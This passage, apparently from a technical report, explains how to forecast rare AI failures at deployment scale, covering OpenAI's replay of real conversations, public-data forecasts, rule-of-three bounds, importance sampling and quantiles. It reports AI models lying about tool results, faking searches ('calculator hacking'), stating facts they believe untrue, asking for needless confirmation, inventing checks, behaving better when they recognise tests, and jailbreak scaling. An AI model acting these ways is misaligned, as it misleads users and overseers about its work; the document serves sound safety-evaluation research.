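They show how much the weights matter with two reading tests, one of yes/no questions and one of multiple-choice questions from school examinations. GPT-4o answered 91% of the yes/no questions correctly but only 55% of the examination questions. Its overall failure rate would be about 13% if examination questions made up 10% of use and yes/no questions the rest, but about 41% if examination questions made up 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so its failure rate would rise only from about 11% to 15%. A forecaster who was unsure about the mix could therefore predict Sonnet's average fairly precisely, but not GPT-4o's.

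These are wrong answers, not misconduct, but the arithmetic is the same. The weights are hypothetical because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no record of real use. They set the default weights by the sizes of the benchmarks, then varied them to show the effect. They also allow the weights to be probability distributions, so uncertainty about how people will use a model widens the forecast's range.

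When a profile consists of broad categories, someone still has to choose the prompts within each one. Giving "requests about security" the correct weight helps little if the test's security prompts are nothing like the ones users write.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid defining categories by sampling what users wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The team chooses user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. The unreleased model then writes the next response. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions, checks each response for a particular kind of misbehaviour, and the share of failing responses is the forecast. After release, the team applies the same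 grader to real conversations with the new model and compares the result with the forecast.

A uniform sample contains common requests in proportion to how often users send them, so it needs no explicit weighting. The method estimates Σ w(x) p(x) with a single response per prompt, where x is the whole conversation so far. It does not simulate how the user would have replied to the new model, but in preliminary experiments, continuing for several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

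The model also has difficulty telling replayed conversations from real ones. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional evaluations the figure was at least 98.9%. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and reweighting the test's prompts would not correct for that.

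The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour: eleven kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine mostly about honesty, such as lying about tool results. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4 they registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The model was in public use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the measured rates until the following day.

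### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, and in 13 of the 27 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

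That gap is somewhat less impressive on inspection. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, where the score was four to two, and the rest are retrospective. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model failed the test, so its scores tied from one release to the next and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Counting ties as misses is fair, since a test that no model fails can't reveal a change. But without the extremism cases the score is nine to seven out of ten, and ten cases are too few to establish much of a difference.

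The case for simulation is clearer when the forecast is a rate. GPT-5.2 gave unacceptable help with non-violent crime on 7.7% of the challenging prompts in that category, but in only 13.2 of every 100,000 real responses, a nearly 600-fold difference. To convert test scores into real rates, the team used data from three earlier models to fit a line for each category, relating the log of the score to the log of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, which failed none of the challenging prompts on non-violent crime, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 and simulation predicted 12.0. The real rate was 11.4.

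Simulation beat the converted test scores in six of the nine categories. The difference was statistically significant in the blind analysis (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found an error that had put the test scores at a disadvantage. Correcting it raised p to 0.047, and because they made the correction after seeing the results, they no longer treat the comparison as confirmatory.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all 20 categories and three releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The errors for individual categories varied widely, as these GPT-5.4 results show.

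| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts it believes untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

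Lying about tools became three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. The rate was forecast to fall to 1.7 per 100,000, which would have led a developer relying on the forecast to think the problem was nearly solved, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

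### The test against "no change"

The team had also registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, which takes much less work. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures. Simulation did not beat the simpler method overall. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave p = 0.66.

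In the blind analysis, simulation was ahead on average, but not significantly (p = 0.20). The researchers then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of stating facts it believed untrue as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made "no change" look like a poor forecast in a common category. With the correct rate, simulation's large loss in that category almost exactly cancels its large gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

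Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did well on large changes, which matter most. Its forecast was closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, so a forecaster can't use simulation only for those categories. The comparison also favours simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of the 11.

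The two methods might work better together. Simulation seems to have a consistent bias in some categories, and a forecaster could estimate that bias by also simulating the old model, whose real rate is known. For harassment, the simulated rate fell only slightly, from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying the same proportional fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the 36.5 that the team registered. But for sexual content, the same correction would have made the forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the real rate was 110.

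### Where the errors came from

A replayed forecast can fail because users send the new model different prompts, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release. If r(X → Y) is the rate at which model X misbehaves on replayed conversations from model Y, then

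forecast / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / real rate of 5.4].

The first ratio captures the change in prompts, since its numerator and denominator use the same model and simulation. The second captures the simulation's lack of realism, since its numerator and denominator use prompts from the same release. The two errors can partly cancel if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1.

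The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the simulated responses with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict a usage-weighted average, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can foresee what users will ask.

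Agents' sessions are harder to replay because agents search files, run programs and send requests over networks, and a replay can't restore all the files, programs and network services to their earlier state. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' replies, using some 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When they gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool replies and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

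### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers shared them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

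*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post covering five models, reports that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to tell whether a new model is twice as bad as the last. The forecasts were much worse for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, which is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

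Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking judging whether each response was misaligned. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations. The two sets of prompts were very different, but the models ranked almost identically on both, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Perhaps some general quality of a model determines how it behaves in both. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults such as making things up may also largely determine Petri's overall scores, even though it is designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. A ranking can therefore hold across different prompts even when the rates do not, but the reversals in PropensityBench show that this can't be assumed.

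### What weighting by use leaves out

**Changes in use.** A usage-weighted average depends on when it is measured as well as on the model. Williams and colleagues found that the median category's rate varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt during a release may explain part of this. Small shifts in use matter most when a rare kind of prompt causes most of the failures. If trap prompts rose from 2 to 4 in every 10,000, no one would notice the change in traffic, but the invented assistant's average would almost double, from 4.1 to 8.1 in 100,000.

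Using the most recent conversations should help. The team sampled from long periods to even out seasonal effects, but later concluded that recent data might have been better. A forecaster can also specify the period a prediction covers. The GPT-5.4 forecasts covered days 7 to 21 after release, so a surge of homework in the autumn could not have affected how they scored.

Recent conversations don't include the requests people will make once a model gains a new ability, such as managing a user's bank account. Williams and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about such a step change, since the GPT-5 models were fairly similar to one another. Old prompts can still reveal new faults in a model. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search through replayed conversations from its predecessor would have found it before release. For new features,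 a forecaster can at best write plausible prompts, guess how often users will send similar ones, and report that part of the forecast separately.

OpenAI's sample leaves out users who do not let the company use their data to improve models. It also omits temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that connects to the models directly. People with something to hide may well prefer a temporary chat. If a fifth of all use were missing and had ten times the failure rate of the rest, the true average would be 2.8 times the measured one. A developer could replay some of the missing kinds of use separately, as OpenAI did with its employees' coding sessions. If it doesn't, the prediction should name the narrower population, for example "ChatGPT conversations without attachments, from users who share their data".

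**Severity.** An average counts every failure equally. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system can be reliable but unsafe, if it fails rarely but catastrophically. The usual remedy is to multiply each failure by a measure of its cost, c(x), which gives

expected harm per response = Σ w(x) p(x) c(x).

This too has a precedent in software engineering. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Laurie Williams (2014) teaches engineers to combine operational profiles with information about how critical each function is.

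Severity can change which failures seem most urgent. Suppose an invented check does 100 times as much damage on a pressured prompt, where someone is about to ship the code, as on a trap or an ordinary prompt. Pressured prompts cause only 2.4% of the assistant's failures but would account for 71% of the harm. The factor of 100 is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. If a forecaster publishes the failure rate for each class alongside the weights, readers can substitute their own weights.

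Weighting by severity doesn't help if a catastrophic failure never appears in the sample, because it then adds nothing to the measured average. OpenAI, for example, does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

When failures are concentrated among a few users, the average over all responses can be far from what any user experiences. Suppose that companies with unreliable servers, like the one in the previous section, make up 2% of the invented assistant's use and encounter all the traps. Their rate of invented checks is about 1 in 500, while everyone else's is about 1 in 900,000. The overall rate of 4.1 in 100,000 is correct, but it is far from either group's rate.

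A uniform sample of messages also gives the most weight to the users who write the most. This may be right for a coding assistant, but it is less obviously right for the categories OpenAI calls mental health and emotional reliance, where the model reinforces a user's delusions or encourages unhealthy dependence. The forecasts count responses, so one person who received 50 such responses would count the same as 50 people who received one each. A forecaster concerned with the number of people harmed could instead average over users, by calculating the share who receive at least one such response in a month.

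The other solution is to predict a separate rate for each group. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' method does this, so a programmer can look up the reliability for coding and ignore the rest. These rates are less precise than the overall average because each is based on fewer conversations. A group that makes up 1% of a sample of 200,000 conversations contributes only 2,000. If none of those contained a failure, the group's true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 670, at 95% confidence. A developer who suspects that a particular group is at risk should therefore sample more of its conversations, then weight the group by its real share when calculating the overall average.

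## How does behaviour that is rare per query become near certain in deployment?

An evaluator who tests the invented coding assistant on 10,000 prompts sampled from real use has about a 66% chance of seeing no made-up checks. A company that sends the assistant a million prompts a day should expect about 41 made-up checks every day. The model is the same, but the company collects a hundred times as many responses each day as the evaluator did in the whole test.

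### From one response to a million

The chance that one response to a random prompt from real use shows the behaviour is the usage-weighted average, A, so the chance of a clean response is 1 − A. If each of n responses answers a fresh prompt, drawn independently from the same population, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − A)^n. The aggregate risk is therefore

R(n) = 1 − (1 − A)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−nA),

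where the approximation is very good for small A. The separate values of p(x) have dropped out, so it doesn't matter how unevenly the failures fall across prompts, provided that no prompt comes up twice.

The chance of at least one failure is 63% when the expected number of failures, nA, is 1, 95% when it is 3, and 99% when it is 4.6. The invented assistant reaches these levels after about 24,000, 73,000 and 112,000 responses. The last column below shows its risk if the developer completely repairs the trap prompts, which lowers A to 1.1 in a million.

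| Responses | Risk of at least one invented check | Risk after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 34% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 10% |
| 1 million | over 99.99% | 67% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At a million responses a day, the repair lengthens the average wait for the first failure from 35 minutes to 22 hours, but about 1.1 failures a day remain. The chance of a week without a failure is about 1 in 2,200.

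### How many queries a real product handles

A million responses a day is modest for a popular product. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counts 2.627 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in late June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. By July, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week. Volume has probably grown since. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a summary of its September developer conference, gives a total of 1.2 billion users, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time. If the 1.2 billion are weekly users and each sends as many messages as in 2025, they send about 4.4 billion a day.

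Chatterji and colleagues classify 4.2% of messages as related to computer programming, or roughly 110 million a day in June 2025. At that volume, the invented assistant would fabricate about 4,500 checks a day, and about 120 a day after the repair.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the example of a failure with a probability of one in a billion, which could still happen many times if more than a billion people ran AI agents continuously. On the June 2025 message count alone, such a failure would occur 2.6 times a day, or about 960 times a year. OpenAI's replay of past conversations can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so a behaviour just below that limit could occur 13,000 times a day and go unmeasured.

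These calculations treat ChatGPT as a single model, but several models share the traffic, so n for any one of them is smaller. The count also leaves out business accounts, which makes the total too low.

Choosing the right failure rate matters as much as choosing the right query volume. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) note that GPT-5.2 Thinking broke the rules at a rate of 0.0559% on OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks, which they convert to over 500 failures per million queries. That figure applies only to queries like those in the benchmarks and could be far too high for ordinary messages.

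### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a test on N prompts from real use finds no failures. An evaluator can ask how large A could be without making that result surprising. If surprising means a chance below 5%, the limit is the value of A at which

(1 − A)^N = 0.05, so A ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean responses, the upper bound on A is 3 in 10,000. The invented assistant's true rate is about a seventh of that, so the bound is correct, but it allows 300 failures a day at a million responses a day.

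The 3 comes from using a one-sided bound at 95% confidence. Kim and colleagues report an upper limit of 5.3 in a million for models that made no errors in a million trials. Their intervals are two-sided at 99% confidence, which leaves half a percent at each end, and −ln(0.005) is 5.3.

The rule also shows how large a test must be to support a claim about a deployment. If a test of N responses finds no failures, the expected number of failures in the next n responses is at most 3n/N. To show that we should expect fewer than one failure, an evaluator therefore needs a failure-free test three times as large as the deployment. To show that the chance of any failure is at most 5%, the test must be about 58 times as large. No developer will run either test before releasing a product that handles billions of queries a day.

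The bound holds only for prompts like those in the test and for failures the grader catches. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/N.

### How many responses a precise estimate takes

Once a test does find failures, the precision of the estimated rate depends almost entirely on how many it finds. With N independent responses to fresh prompts, the standard error relative to A is

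√(A(1 − A)/N) / A ≈ 1/√(NA),

or one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. The invented assistant needs about 2.4 million responses to produce that many, and after the repair it would need 91 million. Kim and colleagues do the same sum for a model that is right 99.999% of the time, a standard engineers call "five nines", and arrive at 10 million responses. Even then, the 95% range runs about 20% either way, and halving it takes four times as many responses.

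Reusing prompts increases the number of responses needed. If the evaluator samples ten responses to each prompt instead of one, they need 6.7 million responses in total to reach the same precision for the invented assistant.

Tests of ordinary size can't distinguish between very reliable models. On one type of school mathematics problem, Kim and colleagues estimate an error rate of 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and 0.0614% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On a test of 1,000 such problems, gpt-oss-20b would get a perfect score 78% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 54% of the time. The most likely result would be a tie at 100%, even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B makes 2.4 times as many mistakes.

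### Retrying the same prompt

The formula for R(n) requires a fresh prompt for every response. A user who presses "regenerate" a hundred times, or a program that resends a request until it likes the answer, samples repeatedly from one p(x). For k responses to a single prompt taken at random from real use, the chance of at least one failure is

Σ w(x) [1 − (1 − p(x))^k].

For k = 100, the trap prompts contribute 0.02%, because traps are 0.02% of use and a hundred attempts on one almost always produce at least one failure. The pressured prompts add 0.01% and the ordinary ones 0.001%, for a total of about 0.03%. Putting the average rate into the formula for fresh prompts gives 0.41%.

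| Responses | Each to a fresh prompt | All to one random prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.41% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 34% | 0.75% |

The gap always goes in this direction because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downwards as p rises, so its average over different prompts can't exceed its value at the average p. Retries don't change the expected number of failures, which is kA in both columns. A hundred retries on a random prompt rarely produce any failures, but when they do, they produce 13 on average.

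Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this formula to explain a puzzle in data on jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse. Earlier researchers had made many independent attempts on each of 159 harmful requests. On any single request, the chance that all k attempts had failed shrank exponentially, as (1 − p)^k. Across all the requests, the share still unanswered shrank much more slowly, roughly as k^(−b) for some constant b. If b were 0.5, halving that share would take four times as many attempts.

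The decline is slow because some requests have very small p. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the requests. The share that has not succeeded after k attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1), or about 1% after 100 attempts. Someone who used only the average p of 0.5 would predict 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10^−31. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the slow decline appears when the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1), and, under mild conditions, only then. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow this pattern because every request succeeded on it within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no group of requests with very small p to slow the decline.

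An attacker chooses a prompt rather than picking one at random, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p(x))^k. Jones and colleagues describe a jailbreak that fails in thousands of attempts during testing and then works after perhaps a million in deployment. If each attempt succeeds one time in a million, 5,000 attempts have a 0.5% chance of producing a success and a million have a 63% chance. Jones and colleagues estimate such risks from a small test by extrapolating from its highest values of p(x).

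### Failures with a common cause

Fresh prompts can also be linked. Suppose a faulty update breaks the assistant's checking tool on one day in 50, and traps make up 1% of prompts on that day and none on other days. Traps are still 0.02% of use over the long run, so A is unchanged. But at a million responses a day, the company now sees about 2,000 invented checks on the bad day and about one on each of the others, instead of 41 every day.

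An evaluator who sampled a million responses on a normal day would conclude, with apparently high precision, that the assistant fails about once in a million responses. But the risk here depends on how often bad days occur, so the relevant sample size is the number of days. A run of thirty days without a broken tool has a 55% chance of occurring, and by the rule of three, it rules out only rates above about one bad day in ten.

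Copies of one model working together can fail together because they share a prompt. Suppose a company gives every prompt to five copies of the assistant and believes that a check ran only if at least three of them report it. When a prompt contains a trap, all five copies face it. Each then has a one-in-five chance of making up the check, and at least three do so 5.8% of the time. Across all prompts, the company accepts a false report about 1.2 times in 100,000. That rate is only 3.5 times lower than with one copy, though the company pays for five times the computing. If each copy failed independently at the average rate, three or more would be wrong less than once in a trillion prompts.

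That calculation still assumes that the copies decide independently. If they read one another's reports, a single false statement that the tests passed becomes part of the next copy's prompt and may well raise its p(x). Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a new session with no memory. They say that long conversations and agents' work need fundamentally different models, because earlier outcomes affect later ones through memory or tools. A forecaster can avoid some of this difficulty by treating each session as the unit, so that A is the share of sessions with a failure and n is the number of sessions. This accounts for dependence within a session but not between sessions, such as when a shared tool breaks for everyone.

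### When the average itself is uncertain

Forecasters usually don't know A, and putting their best estimate into the formula can produce a far too confident forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks A is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000. The mean is about 5 in 100,000, which gives a 99.4% risk over 100,000 responses. But the risk is 9.5% if the lower rate is correct and almost 100% if the higher one is, so the forecast should be about 55%. All the responses share the same unknown rate, so uncertainty about that rate does not average out, however many responses there are.

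Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues account for this by defining reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a stated number of future tasks. Their forecast of that probability incorporates uncertainty about the failure rate. They also start from a set of prior beliefs instead of one, and report the resulting range of answers.

The range can be enormous for rare failures. Take an evaluator who has seen 10,000 clean responses and wants the chance that the next million will be clean as well. If they began by considering every value of A from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the answer is

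(N + 1)/(N + n + 1) = 10,001/1,010,001, or about 1%.

If they instead began with a 50% belief that the model never fails and spread the other 50% evenly across all failure rates, the answer is 99.99%. Neither starting point is very sensible. The first implies an expected failure rate of 50%, and the second gives a language model a 50% chance of having a failure rate of exactly zero. Both forecasts are compatible with the same clean test, so very little of the confidence in either comes from the test, and most comes from the prior.

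### At least one, how many, and how bad

The chance of at least one failure, the expected number of failures and the harm they do can change independently. In the broken-tool example, the expected number stays at 41 a day, while the chance of at least one on a given day falls from nearly 100% to 67%, and the worst days have about fifty times as many failures. A company whose support staff can handle 100 complaints a day would cope easily with the steady version of the assistant, because the daily count would almost never exceed 65. With the other version, the staff would be overwhelmed one day in 50.

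For minor failures in a busy product, it is close to useless to predict that at least one will occur. An assistant that made up checks ten times as often as the one in the invented example would also have a risk of practically 100% on its first day, so this risk can't be used to tell the two apart. The expected number of failures can, because it would be ten times higher. A developer who reports that some failure is inevitable at scale likewise tells customers very little, because this is true of good and bad models alike.

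When a single failure would be a disaster, the chance of at least one is a better figure to predict than the number of failures. A second release of the same deadly instructions may add little to the damage of the first, so people want to know whether any release will happen at all. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that where every failure is catastrophic, assessing safety takes the same statistical reasoning as assessing reliability. Most products have failures of both sorts, so a forecaster can predict the number of common, minor failures and the probability of at least one severe failure, each over a stated period.

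### Testing where the failures are

A random sample of 10,000 prompts from the invented assistant's use contains about two traps. An evaluator who suspects that traps are the problem would rather test hundreds of them and correct for the excess afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If the evaluator draws prompt x with probability q(x) instead of its real share w(x), the estimate is

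Â = (1/N) Σ B(oᵢ) w(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where oᵢ is the response to the i-th prompt. Each failure counts for less if the evaluator has oversampled its prompt, and for more if they have undersampled it. On average the estimate equals A, as long as q(x) is above zero for every prompt in real use that can fail. A prompt that the evaluator never draws adds nothing to the estimate, however often it fails in practice.

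Suppose the evaluator takes 1,000 prompts, 500 of them traps and 500 from the rest of use. A trap's weight is 0.0002/0.5, or 0.0004. About 100 of the 500 traps will produce an invented check, so the traps contribute 100 × 0.0004/1,000, which is 4 in 100,000. The relative error of this term is

√(0.2 × 0.8/500) / 0.2 ≈ 9%.

A thousand responses have measured the dominant source of failures about as precisely as 2.4 million random ones would have measured the whole average.

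The saving depends on knowing what share of use the traps make up. If the share is 0.04% and the evaluator believes it is 0.02%, the estimate is half what it should be, and more testing on traps won't correct it. Estimating the share to within 10% means sorting about half a million real prompts, but doesn't require generating or grading responses. The combined error is then about 13%. The sorting has to be very accurate, because a classifier that mislabels one ordinary prompt in 1,000 as a trap would make traps look six times as common as they are.

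The other 500 prompts are a bigger problem. They will almost certainly produce no failures, in which case the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% for the failure rate on the rest of use, which is 150 times the contribution of the traps. In about one in 1,800 such tests, one of these prompts will produce a failure. Because each prompt has a weight of 2, that failure will raise the estimate by 2 in 1,000, which is fifty times the true average. To show that the rest of use adds less than a tenth of what the traps add, the evaluator would need about 750,000 responses with no failures. Importance sampling is therefore very good at measuring a known problem but much less good at showing that there are no others.

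### Finding the failures automatically

Kim and colleagues tested a way to find failure-prone prompts. They took nine templates for school mathematics problems and varied the names, objects and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one template, a juggler has a certain number of balls, a fraction of the balls are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. They gave the problems to three small models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They took a majority vote over several answers to each version and counted a failure when the vote was wrong.

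The failures were concentrated on particular input values. On the juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the water's part of the ratio was 1, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. On a third problem, 81% of Gemini's failures came when the area was 35, because it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

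To exploit this, the researchers use the cross-entropy method. They first sample all versions of a problem equally and note which ones fail. They then shift the sampling towards the names and numbers that appear in the failures, and repeat this for ten rounds. Finally, they mix in some of the original distribution, so that no version becomes too unlikely, and estimate the failure rate with importance weights. Some of the savings are listed below, each calculated as the number of trials uniform sampling needs divided by the number their method needs for the same precision.

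| Model and template | Majority of 4 | Majority of 8 | Majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 1.06 | 2.75 | 156.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 2 | 2.54 | 4.41 | 11.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 0 | 3.68 | 6.50 | 16.41 |

The 156-fold saving is an outlier. It fell to about 85-fold when the researchers mixed in more of the original distribution, and most of the other savings were between 1- and 20-fold. Voting helps because it removes random slips and leaves the errors a model makes consistently, which are easier to find. Gemini's failures on template 4 were more common, at 2.6%, and more spread out, and the method saved nothing there.

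Most products give users one answer without a vote, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well in that case. Their problems also have a short list of variable parts with known probabilities, which users' prompts lack. The method adjusts its sampling based only on failures it has already found, so if the first round finds none, the sampling stays the same. A round of 100,000 prompts from the invented assistant's use would contain about four failures, which might be enough to start from, but a behaviour that occurs once in a billion responses would almost certainly not appear in any of the ten rounds.

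Still, the concentration of failures in a few inputs is encouraging for developers. If they learn that 2/7 causes most of the errors, they can add similar cases to the training data.

### Rare responses to one prompt

Other researchers look for rare failures among the possible responses to a single prompt. *Iterative Unalignment* does this with importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues also used. It draws responses from a version of the model that produces the harmful one more often.

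Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not use a second model. They pause responses partway, use the model's internal activity to judge which ones are heading towards the failure, and sample more continuations of those. Suppose one response in 1,000 opens in a suspicious way, and one in 1,000 of those goes on to cause harm, so the chance of harm is one in a million. An evaluator could sample 100,000 openings, keep the 100 or so suspicious ones and continue each of them 1,000 times. If the suspicious openings are about equally dangerous, this gives a relative error of about 14% from 200,000 samples, some of them partial. Direct sampling would need 50 million full responses for the same precision.

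This yields p(x) for one prompt. To get A, the evaluator still has to find the prompts that matter and weight them by use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies events as rare as one in a billion, in which a model ranks one particular token as the most likely to come next. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the event, so it gave an estimate of zero. The method also requires the exact probability of every input, which nobody has for the prompts that users write. The nearest practical substitute is to count how often each class of prompt appears in the product's logs.

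## When should a prediction name an upper quantile?

The invented coding assistant averages 4.1 made-up checks per 100,000 responses, but its rate on trap prompts is one in five. An upper quantile can show that higher rate when the average doesn't. Q(n) is the level of p(x) that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, so it indicates roughly how bad the worst of n prompts will be. For the assistant, Q(1,000) is 1 in 10,000 and Q(10,000) is 1 in 5.

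### How bad the worst of n prompts will be

Suppose users send n prompts, each an independent draw from the same population, and no two prompts have exactly the same p(x). Each prompt has a chance of 1 − 1/n of falling below Q(n). The chance that at least one of them reaches it is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

Q(n) is a typical value for the worst prompt, but the worst prompt's value is worse than Q(n) more than half the time. The same calculation works for other levels.

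| Level | Chance that the worst of n prompts reaches it |
|---|---|
| Q(n/3) | 95% |
| Q(n) | 63% |
| Q(1.44n) | 50% |
| Q(10n) | 10% |
| Q(20n) | 5% |

A forecaster who wants a 90% range for the worst of n prompts can therefore give Q(n/3) to Q(20n). This range can be very wide. For 1,000 prompts to the invented assistant, it runs from 1 in 10,000 to 0.2, because a batch of that size has an 18% chance of containing at least one trap. The worst prompt has a p(x) of 0.2 if the batch contains a trap and 1 in 10,000 if it doesn't.

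### Predictions that call for a quantile

Upper quantiles matter most when people keep using the same prompt. Suppose 10,000 companies each write one standing instruction for an assistant and use it for a year. The developer can use the average failure rate across companies to estimate the total number of failures. But every day of that year, the unluckiest company will face a failure rate somewhere near Q(10,000), taken over the instructions that companies write.

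Individual users face a milder version of this problem. A programmer who sends the hypothetical assistant 50 prompts a day will send 5,000 in 100 days, and there is a 63% chance that at least one will be a trap. The chance that they will see an invented check is only 19%, because even a trap usually gets an honest answer. If the programmer wants to know whether they will be misled, the forecaster should give the aggregate risk. If they are writing a script that sends the same request every night, they need to know the chance that the request they picked is one that fails routinely.

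The exceedance fraction suits a developer who has a threshold in mind. A developer who has decided to repair any kind of prompt that fails more than 1% of the time would want to know what fraction of prompts exceed that rate. If 1 in 5,000 do, that makes 200 a day at a million prompts a day.

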